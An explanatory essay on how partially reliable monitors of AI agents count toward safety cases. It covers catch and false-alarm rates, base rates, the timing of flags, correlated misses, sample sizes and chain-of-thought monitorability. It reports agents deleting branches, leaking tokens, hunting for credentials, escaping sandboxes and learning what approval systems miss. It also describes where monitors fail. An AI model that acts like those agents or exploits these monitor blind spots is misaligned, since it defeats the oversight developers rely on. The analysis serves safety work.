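# How partially reliable monitoring can count toward an AI safety argument

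## What is an AI safety case, and where does a monitor fit into it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the practice. A growing part of the evidence they can offer comes from monitors, which are people, programs or models that review an AI system's reasoning, actions or internal signals and raise alarms. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment. These monitors miss some of the harmful behavior they are meant to detect, which makes it hard to say how much a developer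 can rely on them in a safety case.

### Origins

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Traditionally, a plant in heavy industry passed if it followed design rules, such as a prescribed thickness for a vessel or a prescribed rating for a valve. Trust in that method declined after disasters that included the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case makes the company responsible for that assessment. The company has to argue that its particular plant, run in a particular way, is safe enough,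 and reviewers presume the plant is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

The standard definition of a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry takes from a British defense standard, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A case made for a coding agent in a sealed test environment therefore no longer applies once engineers connect the agent to a live database.

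Safety cases can also go badly wrong. The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had a history of fuel leaks, and pipes at 400 degrees ran through the bottom of its fuselage. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and safety cases* that work on the aircraft's safety case had gone to contractors in 2004–05 and "produced a large amount of paper". Assurance engineers speak of "paper safety" when people use a document to rubber-stamp a decision instead of to inform it. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

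Feakins and colleagues see another weakness in AI safety cases, which mostly concern the moment of deployment. They argue that engineers trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because its test flights ended without a crash. The objection applies to monitoring because a clean monitoring record is the same kind of evidence as a successful test flight, in that someone looked and found nothing wrong. Some developers now start documenting safety earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it has not yet reached.

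### The parts, in a small example

Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objective becomes the top claim, and the argument breaks that claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim has to concern an outcome, because a claim about process, such as "The developer tested the agent with the best available methods", can be true even if the agent later wipes a database.

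Take a company that wants its engineers to use an AI coding agent, a model that writes code and runs commands on their machines. The dangers are fairly mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from the company behind the Claude models, lists incidents from an internal log: agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to alter the structure of a production database. A safety case for three months of internal use might run like this:

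- Top claim: in three months of internal use, the chance that the agent causes a loss the company cannot reverse is below 0.1%.
- Sub-claim: the agent seldom attempts a harmful action. Evidence: its behavior in tests and in earlier, supervised use.
- Sub-claim: when it does attempt one, a monitor usually stops it. Evidence: in tests the monitor flagged 90% of harmful attempts, and 2% of harmless activity.
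- Sub-claim: the company can restore most of what the agent could damage. Evidence: a rehearsal in which engineers rebuilt the database from a backup that the agent cannot reach.
- Sub-claim: these conditions will last for the three months. Evidence: a company rule that a new model or wider permissions require a new safety case.

The monitor's figures are invented but plausible. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6% of the same set. The threshold in the top claim is lenient because the worst outcome here is a severe but brief disruption to one company. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths must be below one in ten million per year.

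The list becomes an argument when reasoning connects its items. An irreversible loss requires an attempt, a miss by the monitor and a target that no backup covers, so if each of these is uncommon and they do not tend to occur together, the loss is rare. Each piece of evidence also needs a reason why it supports its claim. For example, the monitor's test score supports a claim about real use only if the test attempts resemble real ones, and someone has to argue that they do. A specific reason to doubt such a step is called a defeater. Writers of AI safety cases have sometimes left out this reasoning. Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework in which evidence is listed directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

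### Cannot, is prevented, will not

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into inability (the system cannot cause the harm), control (safeguards prevent it from causing the harm) and trustworthiness (it could cause the harm but reliably will not). It adds a fourth, deference, in which people rely on the judgment of credible AI advisors, for when systems become too complex for humans to assess. Inability, control and trustworthiness are still the usual terms, for instance in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025).

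To argue inability, a red team, people who play the attacker, works out how the system could cause the harm. The team then designs simpler tasks that the system would have to master first, and shows that it fails at them even after training meant to bring out the skill. The argument has to hold for a system on unmonitored servers, so a monitor adds nothing as a barrier. But a monitor can help show that the test was fair, since a low score means little if the model held back. Taylor, summarizing the UK AI Security Institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (2026), lists detecting evaluation gaming, in which a model recognizes a test and changes its behavior, among the uses of reading a model's reasoning. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues could sketch a safety case for a model of the day on inability alone, but that argument isn't available for the coding agent because it can delete a database.

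In a control argument, developers accept that an AI system is able to cause harm and rely on safeguards to prevent it. They conservatively assume that some models or users will pursue the best harmful strategy available to them, and a red team tries such strategies against the safeguards. Monitoring fits best in this category. Clymer and colleagues list it as a control argument in its own right and rated it among the highest overall for practicality, strength and scalability, though no argument on their list earned full marks.

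To show that a system is trustworthy, evaluators test it in many different circumstances, find its behavior consistent with some property, such as following the developer's rules, and argue that the property will persist in use. The last step is the difficult one because real use may differ from the tests, and millions of sessions may include rare inputs that the tests did not. A monitor in live use helps by collecting observations under conditions that the tests could not reproduce.

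*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts that inability and control arguments will both eventually fail as models improve, because each depends on the system's capabilities staying below some threshold. A control argument requires the red team's attacks to be at least as good as the system's own, which is hard to defend once the system matches human experts. Developers would then have to rely on trustworthiness arguments. A monitor's record would matter more as evidence about the system than the monitor's ability to block actions, provided that growing capability has not made the record unreliable too.

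### What a monitor reads

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. A monitor that reads the CoT may detect what the model intends to do before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, recommended investing in this method alongside existing safeguards, while acknowledging that it misses some misbehavior. Similarly, the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes a fragile opportunity that technical and commercial pressures could end.

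A monitor can also read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. Taylor treats action-only monitoring as a baseline that works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Deleting a production database meets that condition, but adding a subtle error to a thousand lines of new code does not. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring an agent's chain of thought outperforms action-only monitoring in practical settings.

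A monitor can also read a model's internal signals, or activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in these numbers. Taylor notes that simple probes have begun to appear in products, while more advanced methods remain experimental. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds another source, the messages AI systems send to one another.

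These monitors can receive very different evidence about the same incident. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. An action monitor receives the search commands. A CoT monitor might receive the sentence in which the agent decides to look for another token, and a probe returns a score for how closely the activations match a pattern it learned. Anthropic's own monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning. The company regards it as a complement to CoT monitoring, because an agent's reasoning can look innocent even when its action is harmful, but can also reveal an intent that the action does not.

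METR uses "monitorability" to mean how easy or hard an AI system is to monitor. It depends on the monitored system as well as the monitor, so replacing the monitored model may change the catch rate even if the monitor stays the same.

### Stopping an action, or finding it afterward

Anthropic's monitor checks actions that could do real damage before they run, and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorized. At first, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions within 30 minutes after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer process that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and a human response.

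Detecting a harm within half an hour is sometimes soon enough. If an agent leaks an access token, an engineer who learns of it can revoke the token and hope that nobody used it in the meantime. But money that has left an account, or deleted records that nobody backed up, may be impossible to recover. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, argues in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that irreversible and high-stakes actions are the ones that most need a monitor able to halt the agent or call in a human while the agent is working.

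The same 90% detection rate therefore supports different claims depending on when the monitor acts. A monitor that blocks attempts stops nine in ten. If it instead reviews finished sessions, the company learns of nine in ten, which reduces harm only to the extent that someone can still repair the damage or prevent a repeat.

### A layer and a leg

The monitor in the example supports the sub-claim that something usually stops a harmful attempt. In this role it is a layer, a safeguard in the running system that can stop or limit harm. Its record from earlier use also supports a different sub-claim, that the agent seldom attempts harm. This makes the record a leg, one of several separate lines of evidence for the same claim. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes both uses for CoT monitoring. Developers can make a control argument by using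 it to catch a system whose written thoughts point toward a misaligned goal. If they find no such thoughts, they can cite that absence as evidence that the system is trustworthy.

A monitor used as a layer of defense counts for the share of harmful attempts it stops, and only while it is switched on and its alarms lead to action. As evidence, a month without alarms supports the claim that the agent is harmless only to the extent that a harmful agent would have set off alarms in that month. If the monitor would have raised no alarms either way, their absence is not evidence, however long it lasts.

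Suppose the monitor blocks five attempts to leak credentials in its first month. It has done its job as a layer of defense, but the evidence it produced is bad news, because the company now knows that its agent tries to leak credentials. If the month instead passes without an alarm, the monitor has stopped nothing, yet that record may be the best reason anyone has to trust the agent. A monitor that reviews sessions after they end can be a good source of evidence even if it is a poor layer of defense.

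Confusing the two can lead to double counting. A developer might conclude from the quiet month that attempts are rare, then multiply that low attempt rate by the monitor's low miss rate to get a very low risk. Both numbers depend on the same assumed catch rate. If the monitor catches only half as many attempts as the developer believes, more attempts get through and the quiet month is weaker evidence that attempts are rare, so both errors make the risk estimate too low.

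Few developers would rely on a single monitor. Defense in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The layers add more protection when they fail for different reasons, because one shared weakness can defeat several at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of model alignment, sandboxing (confining the model to a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Partnership on AI also recommends layers, arguing that no single control can catch every failure.

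For the coding agent, the layers are the monitor, the backup and any limits the company puts on the agent's access. The monitor stops nine in ten harmful attempts, so a reviewer would be foolish to ignore it but cannot assume that it will stop every attempt. The reviewer has to decide how much credit to give a safeguard that is known to fail sometimes.

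## What does a monitor's catch rate say about risk?

A monitor's catch rate is a conditional number. It gives the share of harmful attempts that the monitor flags, so it applies only once there is an attempt, and it leaves out what a missed attempt costs. Risk depends on all three:

expected harm = number of harmful attempts × miss rate × harm per missed attempt

The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for AI monitors, defines the miss rate as the share of harmful cases that the monitor classifies as harmless.

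Suppose engineers give the coding agent 100,000 tasks in three months, and 1 task in 10,000 contains a harmful attempt. With its 90% catch rate, now counted per task, the monitor misses one of the ten attempts. If backups cover all but 1 in 100 of the things the agent might damage, the expected number of irreversible losses is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance of one such loss. Without the monitor, the chance would be about 10%. The safety case still fails despite this tenfold reduction, because the remaining risk is ten times the 0.1% allowed by the case's top claim.

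Testing the monitor gives the company only the miss rate of 0.1 in that product. The company has to get the number of attempts from somewhere else, and if it estimates that number from the monitor's alarms, the estimate depends on the same catch rate. Nine confirmed attempts imply ten in total if the catch rate is 90%, but twenty if it is 45%, which would mean the monitor missed eleven.

The last term is the harm per missed attempt, which is easy to misread as the harm per attempt. If nine of the ten attempts would each take an hour to clean up and the tenth would take a thousand hours, a monitor that catches only the nine small ones has a catch rate of 90% but prevents less than 1% of the harm. Multiplying the ten attempts by the 10% miss rate and the average harm per attempt gives an expected loss of about 101 hours, when the actual loss is 1,000.

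### Catches that come too late

A flag prevents harm only by triggering automated safeguards or human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes, and each step can fail. Suppose the monitor covers 95% of the agent's tasks and catches 90% of the attempts in those tasks, and the company acts in time on 90% of the catches. The company then stops 77% of all attempts (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the effective miss rate is 23% instead of 10%.

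monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, keep such conditions apart for this reason. They propose separate claims that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the developer can trust them. Coverage can matter more than the catch rate. In July 2026 AI agents that were running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their closed environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's own report, according to which its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running on those tests. Whatever its catch rate was, its contribution that day was zero.

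Most tests give a monitor the same credit for an early flag and a late one, so catch rates usually don't show timing. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary detectors that are both 90% accurate. One raises its flag at step 4 of 20 and prevents 80% of the harmful actions that would have followed. The other raises it at the last step, too late to prevent any. The paper measures timing as the share of detected cases in which the flag comes at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. Multiplying this share by the catch rate gives the share of all harmful cases that the detector catches early. A rule-based detector in the study had a catch rate of 86%, but only 23% of those catches fell within the window, so it caught 20% of all harmful cases early. Most of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, so the 86% consisted largely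 of false alarms in sessions that happened to go bad later.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only for flags raised within a window. The window opens when the agent first commits itself to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. The paper gives leaked data as an example of harm that a late flag cannot repair, because nobody can recall the data. The window can be very short, with a median length of ten messages in one of the benchmark's two families of cases and two messages in the other.

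The delay includes the time it takes to flag the attempt, the time it takes someone to notice the alarm, and the time it takes the agent to stop. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes an OpenAI guideline for the second stage, under which a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm by a set deadline. For the third stage, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of the instruction. That is quick for a training run but far too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in one second.

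A late catch therefore counts as a miss when the harm is irreversible. If a third of the example monitor's catches came after the damage, its catch rate for irreversible harms would be 60% and its miss rate 40%, so the company's risk would be 4% rather than 1%.

### Silence and alarms

The calculation so far covers a whole deployment. A reviewer looking at a single task needs to know how likely it is to contain a harmful attempt, given whether the monitor flagged it. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that the task is harmful after seeing the monitor's result equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of that result if the task is harmful to its probability if the task is harmless.

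The monitor stays silent on 10% of harmful tasks and 98% of harmless ones, so silence multiplies the odds of a harmful attempt by 0.10/0.98, or about a tenth. An alarm multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, which is 45. If a task has a 10% prior chance of containing a harmful attempt, the odds are 1 to 9, and silence lowers them to about 1 to 88, a 1.1% chance. If the prior is 50%, silence leaves a 9% chance. Silence divides the odds by about ten whatever the prior, so the reviewer's final estimate depends mostly on the prior.

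An alarm looks like much stronger evidence. Whether it is strong enough depends on the base rate, the share of all tasks that are harmful. Here are 100,000 tasks at two base rates:

| | 1 task in 10 is harmful | 1 task in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks flagged | 9,000 | 9 |
| Harmful tasks missed | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Harmless tasks not flagged | 88,200 | 97,990 |
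| Share of alarms that are real | 83% | 0.45% |
| Share of silent tasks that are harmful | 1.1% | 0.001% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from one column to the other, while the number of real ones falls by a factor of a thousand. People tend to overlook this when they judge a detector by its error rates, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. His example, as given in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012), has a million log records a day, one or two intrusions, and one security officer.

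Axelsson's point also applies to the coding agent. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 0.45% to 0.50%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless tasks.

Published tests can hide the problem because their designers include a high share of harmful cases to have enough to measure. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehavior, corrects for this by reporting what share of alarms would be real if 8% of cases were harmful. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. No model in the test met both conditions. At that 8% rate, the coding company's monitor would meet them easily, missing 10% of harmful cases with about 80% of its alarms real. But if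 only 1 task in 10,000 were harmful, more than 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

The 2% false alarm rate in the running example is per task. If the monitor instead checked each action separately, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, a harmless task of fifty actions would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time, assuming the errors were independent.

### What this does to human review

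The company's monitor raises about 2,009 alarms in three months, or 31 each working day. If each takes ten minutes to review, a reviewer spends about five hours a day on them and sees a real one roughly every seven working days. This workload is manageable, but with 222 false alarms for every real one, the reviewer may not still be reading carefully in the third month. A lecture in UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a detector or ignore it. If the reviewer comes to dismiss one real alarm in three, the combined catch rate of the monitor and reviewer falls from 90% to 60%, and tests of the monitor alone will not reveal the drop.

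*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. One way to ease it is to block the work before checking the alarm. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This spreads the checking over many people, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. Alternatively, the company could send a reviewer only the alarms on tasks that touch something no backup covers. If these are 3% of all tasks, about 60 alarms remain for the three months, fewer than one per working day, and the reviewer can spend an hour on each.

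The company can also move the monitor's cutoff. Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it is above the cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a catch rate is meaningless without its false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged everything, for example, would catch 100%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends setting a budget for false alarms and then choosing the cutoff that catches the most within it. It criticizes the usual summary score for classifiers, which averages over all possible cutoffs, including many that no one would use. Pramod and colleagues also report catch rates at a fixed budget, but theirs allows false alarms on up to 10% of harmless cases. In the coding company, that would be 10,000 false alarms instead of 2,000. A catch rate measured at the larger budget does not apply to a team that can handle only the smaller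 one.

### Repeated attempts

An agent that fails once may try again. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would usually stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of their environment, while a newer model trained for long tasks often kept trying. Such persistence raises the number of attempts in the formula and makes it important to know whether the monitor's misses are independent of one another.

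Suppose an agent makes three attempts, and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if the agent repeats the same kind of action, and a monitor that fails to recognize it once always fails to, then the monitor misses all three 10% of the time. The catch rate per attempt is 90% in both cases, but the company is a hundred times more likely never to find out in the second.

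Reality probably lies between these extremes, though closer to the bad one than one might hope. Suppose half of the misses are bad luck and half come from a blind spot, so that 5% of agents act in a way the monitor never flags. An agent then has about a 5% chance of going undetected over three attempts, and about the same chance over thirty, because extra attempts give the monitor more chances to catch agents it missed by bad luck but don't help it catch those in the blind spot. Misses may also become more frequent as the agent continues, since OpenAI also observed that a model working over long periods can learn what an approval system fails to catch.

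Independent misses have a drawback, which is that they make it more likely that *at least one* attempt gets through. With three attempts, that chance is 27% if misses are independent and 10% if they are fully dependent, although the average number that get through is 0.3 in both cases. With ten attempts and independent misses, the chance rises to 65%. Independent misses are therefore more dangerous if one success is enough for an irreversible loss.

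If misses are independent, the company can respond to an alarm before the monitor misses a later attempt. Shutting the agent down at the first alarm then reduces the expected number of missed attempts out of three from 0.3 to 0.11, because a later attempt happens only if the monitor missed every earlier one. If misses are fully dependent, the number stays at 0.3, because the agents that get through never set off the alarm. A safety case that relies on catching an agent eventually therefore needs evidence about how misses cluster, and a single catch rate does not provide it.

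### How many tests a catch rate needs

The 90% figure has to come from tests, which have sampling error. If the monitor missed 10 of 100 test attempts, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 16% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound). With 100 misses in 1,000 attempts, the bound falls to about 12%.

A monitor that missed nothing in testing still needs an upper bound on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives a value very close to 3/n. Any higher miss rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this 3/n rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They took it from the statistician Hanley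 and advised using it for n above 30.

For monitors the consequences are expensive:

| Catch rate to support, at 95% confidence | Tests needed without a single miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the monitor misses once, the team needs 473 tests instead of 299 to support a 99% catch rate. The team also has to fix the number of tests in advance, or at least account for not having done so, because it can't claim the stated confidence if it keeps testing until its record looks good enough.

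An upper bound on the miss rate is a poor input to the expected-harm formula. After 299 clean tests the 95% bound is 1%, but someone who started out treating every possible value as equally likely would now expect a miss rate of about 0.33%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations and decisions. They prefer to state prior knowledge openly and combine it with the data. A company choosing between two monitors by their upper bounds might keep the worse one only because it had been in use longer and collected more tests. And if a safety case multiplies a 95% bound on the miss rate by a 95% bound on the number of attempts, nobody can say what confidence level applies to the product.

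### Whether the tests resemble the real cases

The figures in the table hold only if each test is an independent draw from the attempts the monitor will encounter in use. The 95% confidence level accounts only for bad luck in that draw. If the team wrote thirty scenarios and tested ten variants of each, it ran 300 tests. But if the variants of a scenario succeed or fail together, those tests provide only about as much information as thirty independent ones, and the bound on the miss rate is close to 10% rather than 1%.

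When misbehavior is rare, there may be almost no natural examples to sample. If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 299 examples would take about three million tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that as models become better behaved, misbehavior in tests may become too rare to measure whether monitors detect it. Researchers therefore construct test cases. Felicia and colleagues generated theirs from 127 patterns of real incidents, partly because real incidents were too rare for statistical analysis, and they concede that the generated cases are cleaner than production logs.

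OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents, on simulated attacks and through audits of current traffic. Each method has a gap that the others only partly fill. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only what somebody noticed, so a catch rate measured on them is likely to be too high. Simulated attacks can go beyond what anyone has noticed, but they are less realistic. Audits of traffic can in principle find attempts the monitor missed, but they are unlikely to when misses are rare. In the coding company, there is one missed attempt among about 98,000 silent tasks, and a reviewer who audits a random thousand of them has about a 1% chance of finding it. If the audit finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful tasks among the silent ones, which is compatible with almost 300 missed attempts.

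Deliberate misbehavior breaks the assumption in a different way. A coding agent that deletes a branch because it misread an instruction does so more or less at random, so a good sample of past mistakes is a fair guide to future ones. An agent or user with a harmful aim chooses how and when to act. OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested among the reasons its results may not generalize to real use. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate safety because a real adversary can always come up with more inventive attacks than those in the benchmark. More tests don't fix this, since even three thousand cases drawn from the wrong population only give a precise estimate of the miss rate for that population.

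The population also changes with time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a catch rate needs a date and the name of the model it was measured on.

### Which claim to make

"The monitor catches 90%" can stand for at least three different claims. Suppose the company's 100 tests looked like this:

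| Hazard | Tests | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked access token | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Deleted code branch | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Deleted database | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The average catch rate, 90%, is the easiest figure to measure and to misuse. It holds in use only if hazards occur in the same proportions as in the tests. The company can check this against its incident log for honest mistakes, but not for an agent that picks its actions with the monitor in mind, because that agent chooses the proportions. Even for honest mistakes, the average is the wrong figure here because it includes harms that engineers can reverse, for example by revoking a token or restoring a branch. The top claim concerns losses that the company cannot reverse, and the catch rate for those is 30%.

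Rates per hazard fit the expected-harm formula much better. The company estimates attempts, miss rate and harm separately for each hazard and adds up the results, so a good score on tokens does not hide a bad one on databases. However, this requires many more tests. Seven misses in ten database tests are compatible with a true miss rate of 91%. Supporting a 99% catch rate for each of ten hazards takes 2,990 tests in total without a miss, or 5,280 if the company wants 95% confidence in all ten at once. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports the same difficulty with false alarms. A limit on the average rate does not limit the rate in the worst group of tasks, and the paper does not claim to control the rate in each group because several groups had too few examples.

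A worst-case rate is the catch rate against the most effective strategy open to the agent. Control arguments that allow for a hostile agent need this rate. Sampling cannot establish it, because an untested strategy might evade the monitor every time. A company can report the catch rate against the best strategy its red team found, together with an argument that the agent would not find a better one. That figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case rate.

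For the coding agent, a usable claim would cover one hazard and one version of the model. The company could claim, for example, that the monitor blocks at least a stated share of that version's attempts to delete a database, before the command runs, at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle. If the company is worried only about mistakes, it can support that share with a sample of realistic mistakes. If the agent might also intend harm, the share should come from tests against the red team's best strategy. The tests in the table would not support a figure of 90% in either case.

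## How reliable is chain-of-thought monitoring, and is it getting worse?

Until the spring of 2026, researchers mostly found that monitors worked much better when they read a model's chain of thought than when they read its actions alone, and saw no clear sign that newer training methods were weakening this kind of monitoring. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reading the chain of thought still helped, but less than it did with the previous model.

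### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does one more step of computation on the results of the layer below. Information moves up the stack and toward later words, so a result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out and reads it back as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 position paper by Korbak and others, concludes that any long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point. The text serves as working memory, as paper does for someone multiplying two six-digit numbers.

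The paper calls this the externalized reasoning property, which also requires that people can by default understand what the model writes. This second condition has weaker support than the need to write. Models first learn to predict human text and tend to keep using words as people do afterward, but nothing in the architecture forces them to. A model could also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

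Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between needing to reason in text and merely tending to. The coding agent could delete a database with one short command and no written reasoning, so a CoT monitor would catch that attempt in advance only if the agent happened to write about it. Planting a flaw that survives weeks of code review probably takes planning, and an agent that cannot plan without text has to write some of the plan where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe risks require this kind of reasoning, but they leave the question open. They warn that for tasks that don't require it, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

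The paper calls the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently build models. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model only for its final answer, so with enough training its written reasoning may drift away from readable English. Developers might also grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and the model may then learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade instead of reasoning that reflects how it reached its answer. Even if developers grade only the answers, training them to look good may change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. A new architecture might also let a model reason at length in its internal numbers, so that it no longer needs the text.

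### OpenAI's tests of 2025

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. In intervention tests, researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring of a coding task. Many of the tests involve no misbehavior, so they still work on a model that rarely misbehaves, but OpenAI does not know how well such tests predict real failures.

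The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The example monitor would score 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero, and one that flipped a coin would score 0.25. The score is useful for comparing models, but it can't be used directly in a risk calculation, because a monitor with a score of 0.81 might catch 90% of cases with a 10% false-alarm rate, or 81% with no false alarms.

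Intervention tests have to estimate what share of the hinted answers a hint caused, because nobody can say which individual answers it caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the hinted answers. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this ratio enters the score. It also explains why the tests do not require a chain of thought to be a complete record. A model that multiplies two long numbers may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation. Monitoring fails when the text leaves out something the monitor needs, or when the monitor cannot understand the text.

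OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that read only actions and final answers. A clear exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors also improved with more time to reason, and improved faster if they could read the chain of thought.

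In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little, though OpenAI cautioned that two runs are weak evidence about much larger ones. To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, which gives it more room to reason without writing. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and a mid-sized model fell well off the trend, so chance may explain some of the differences.

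Asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also helped. Most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought the model wrote before replying, rather than from the reply itself.

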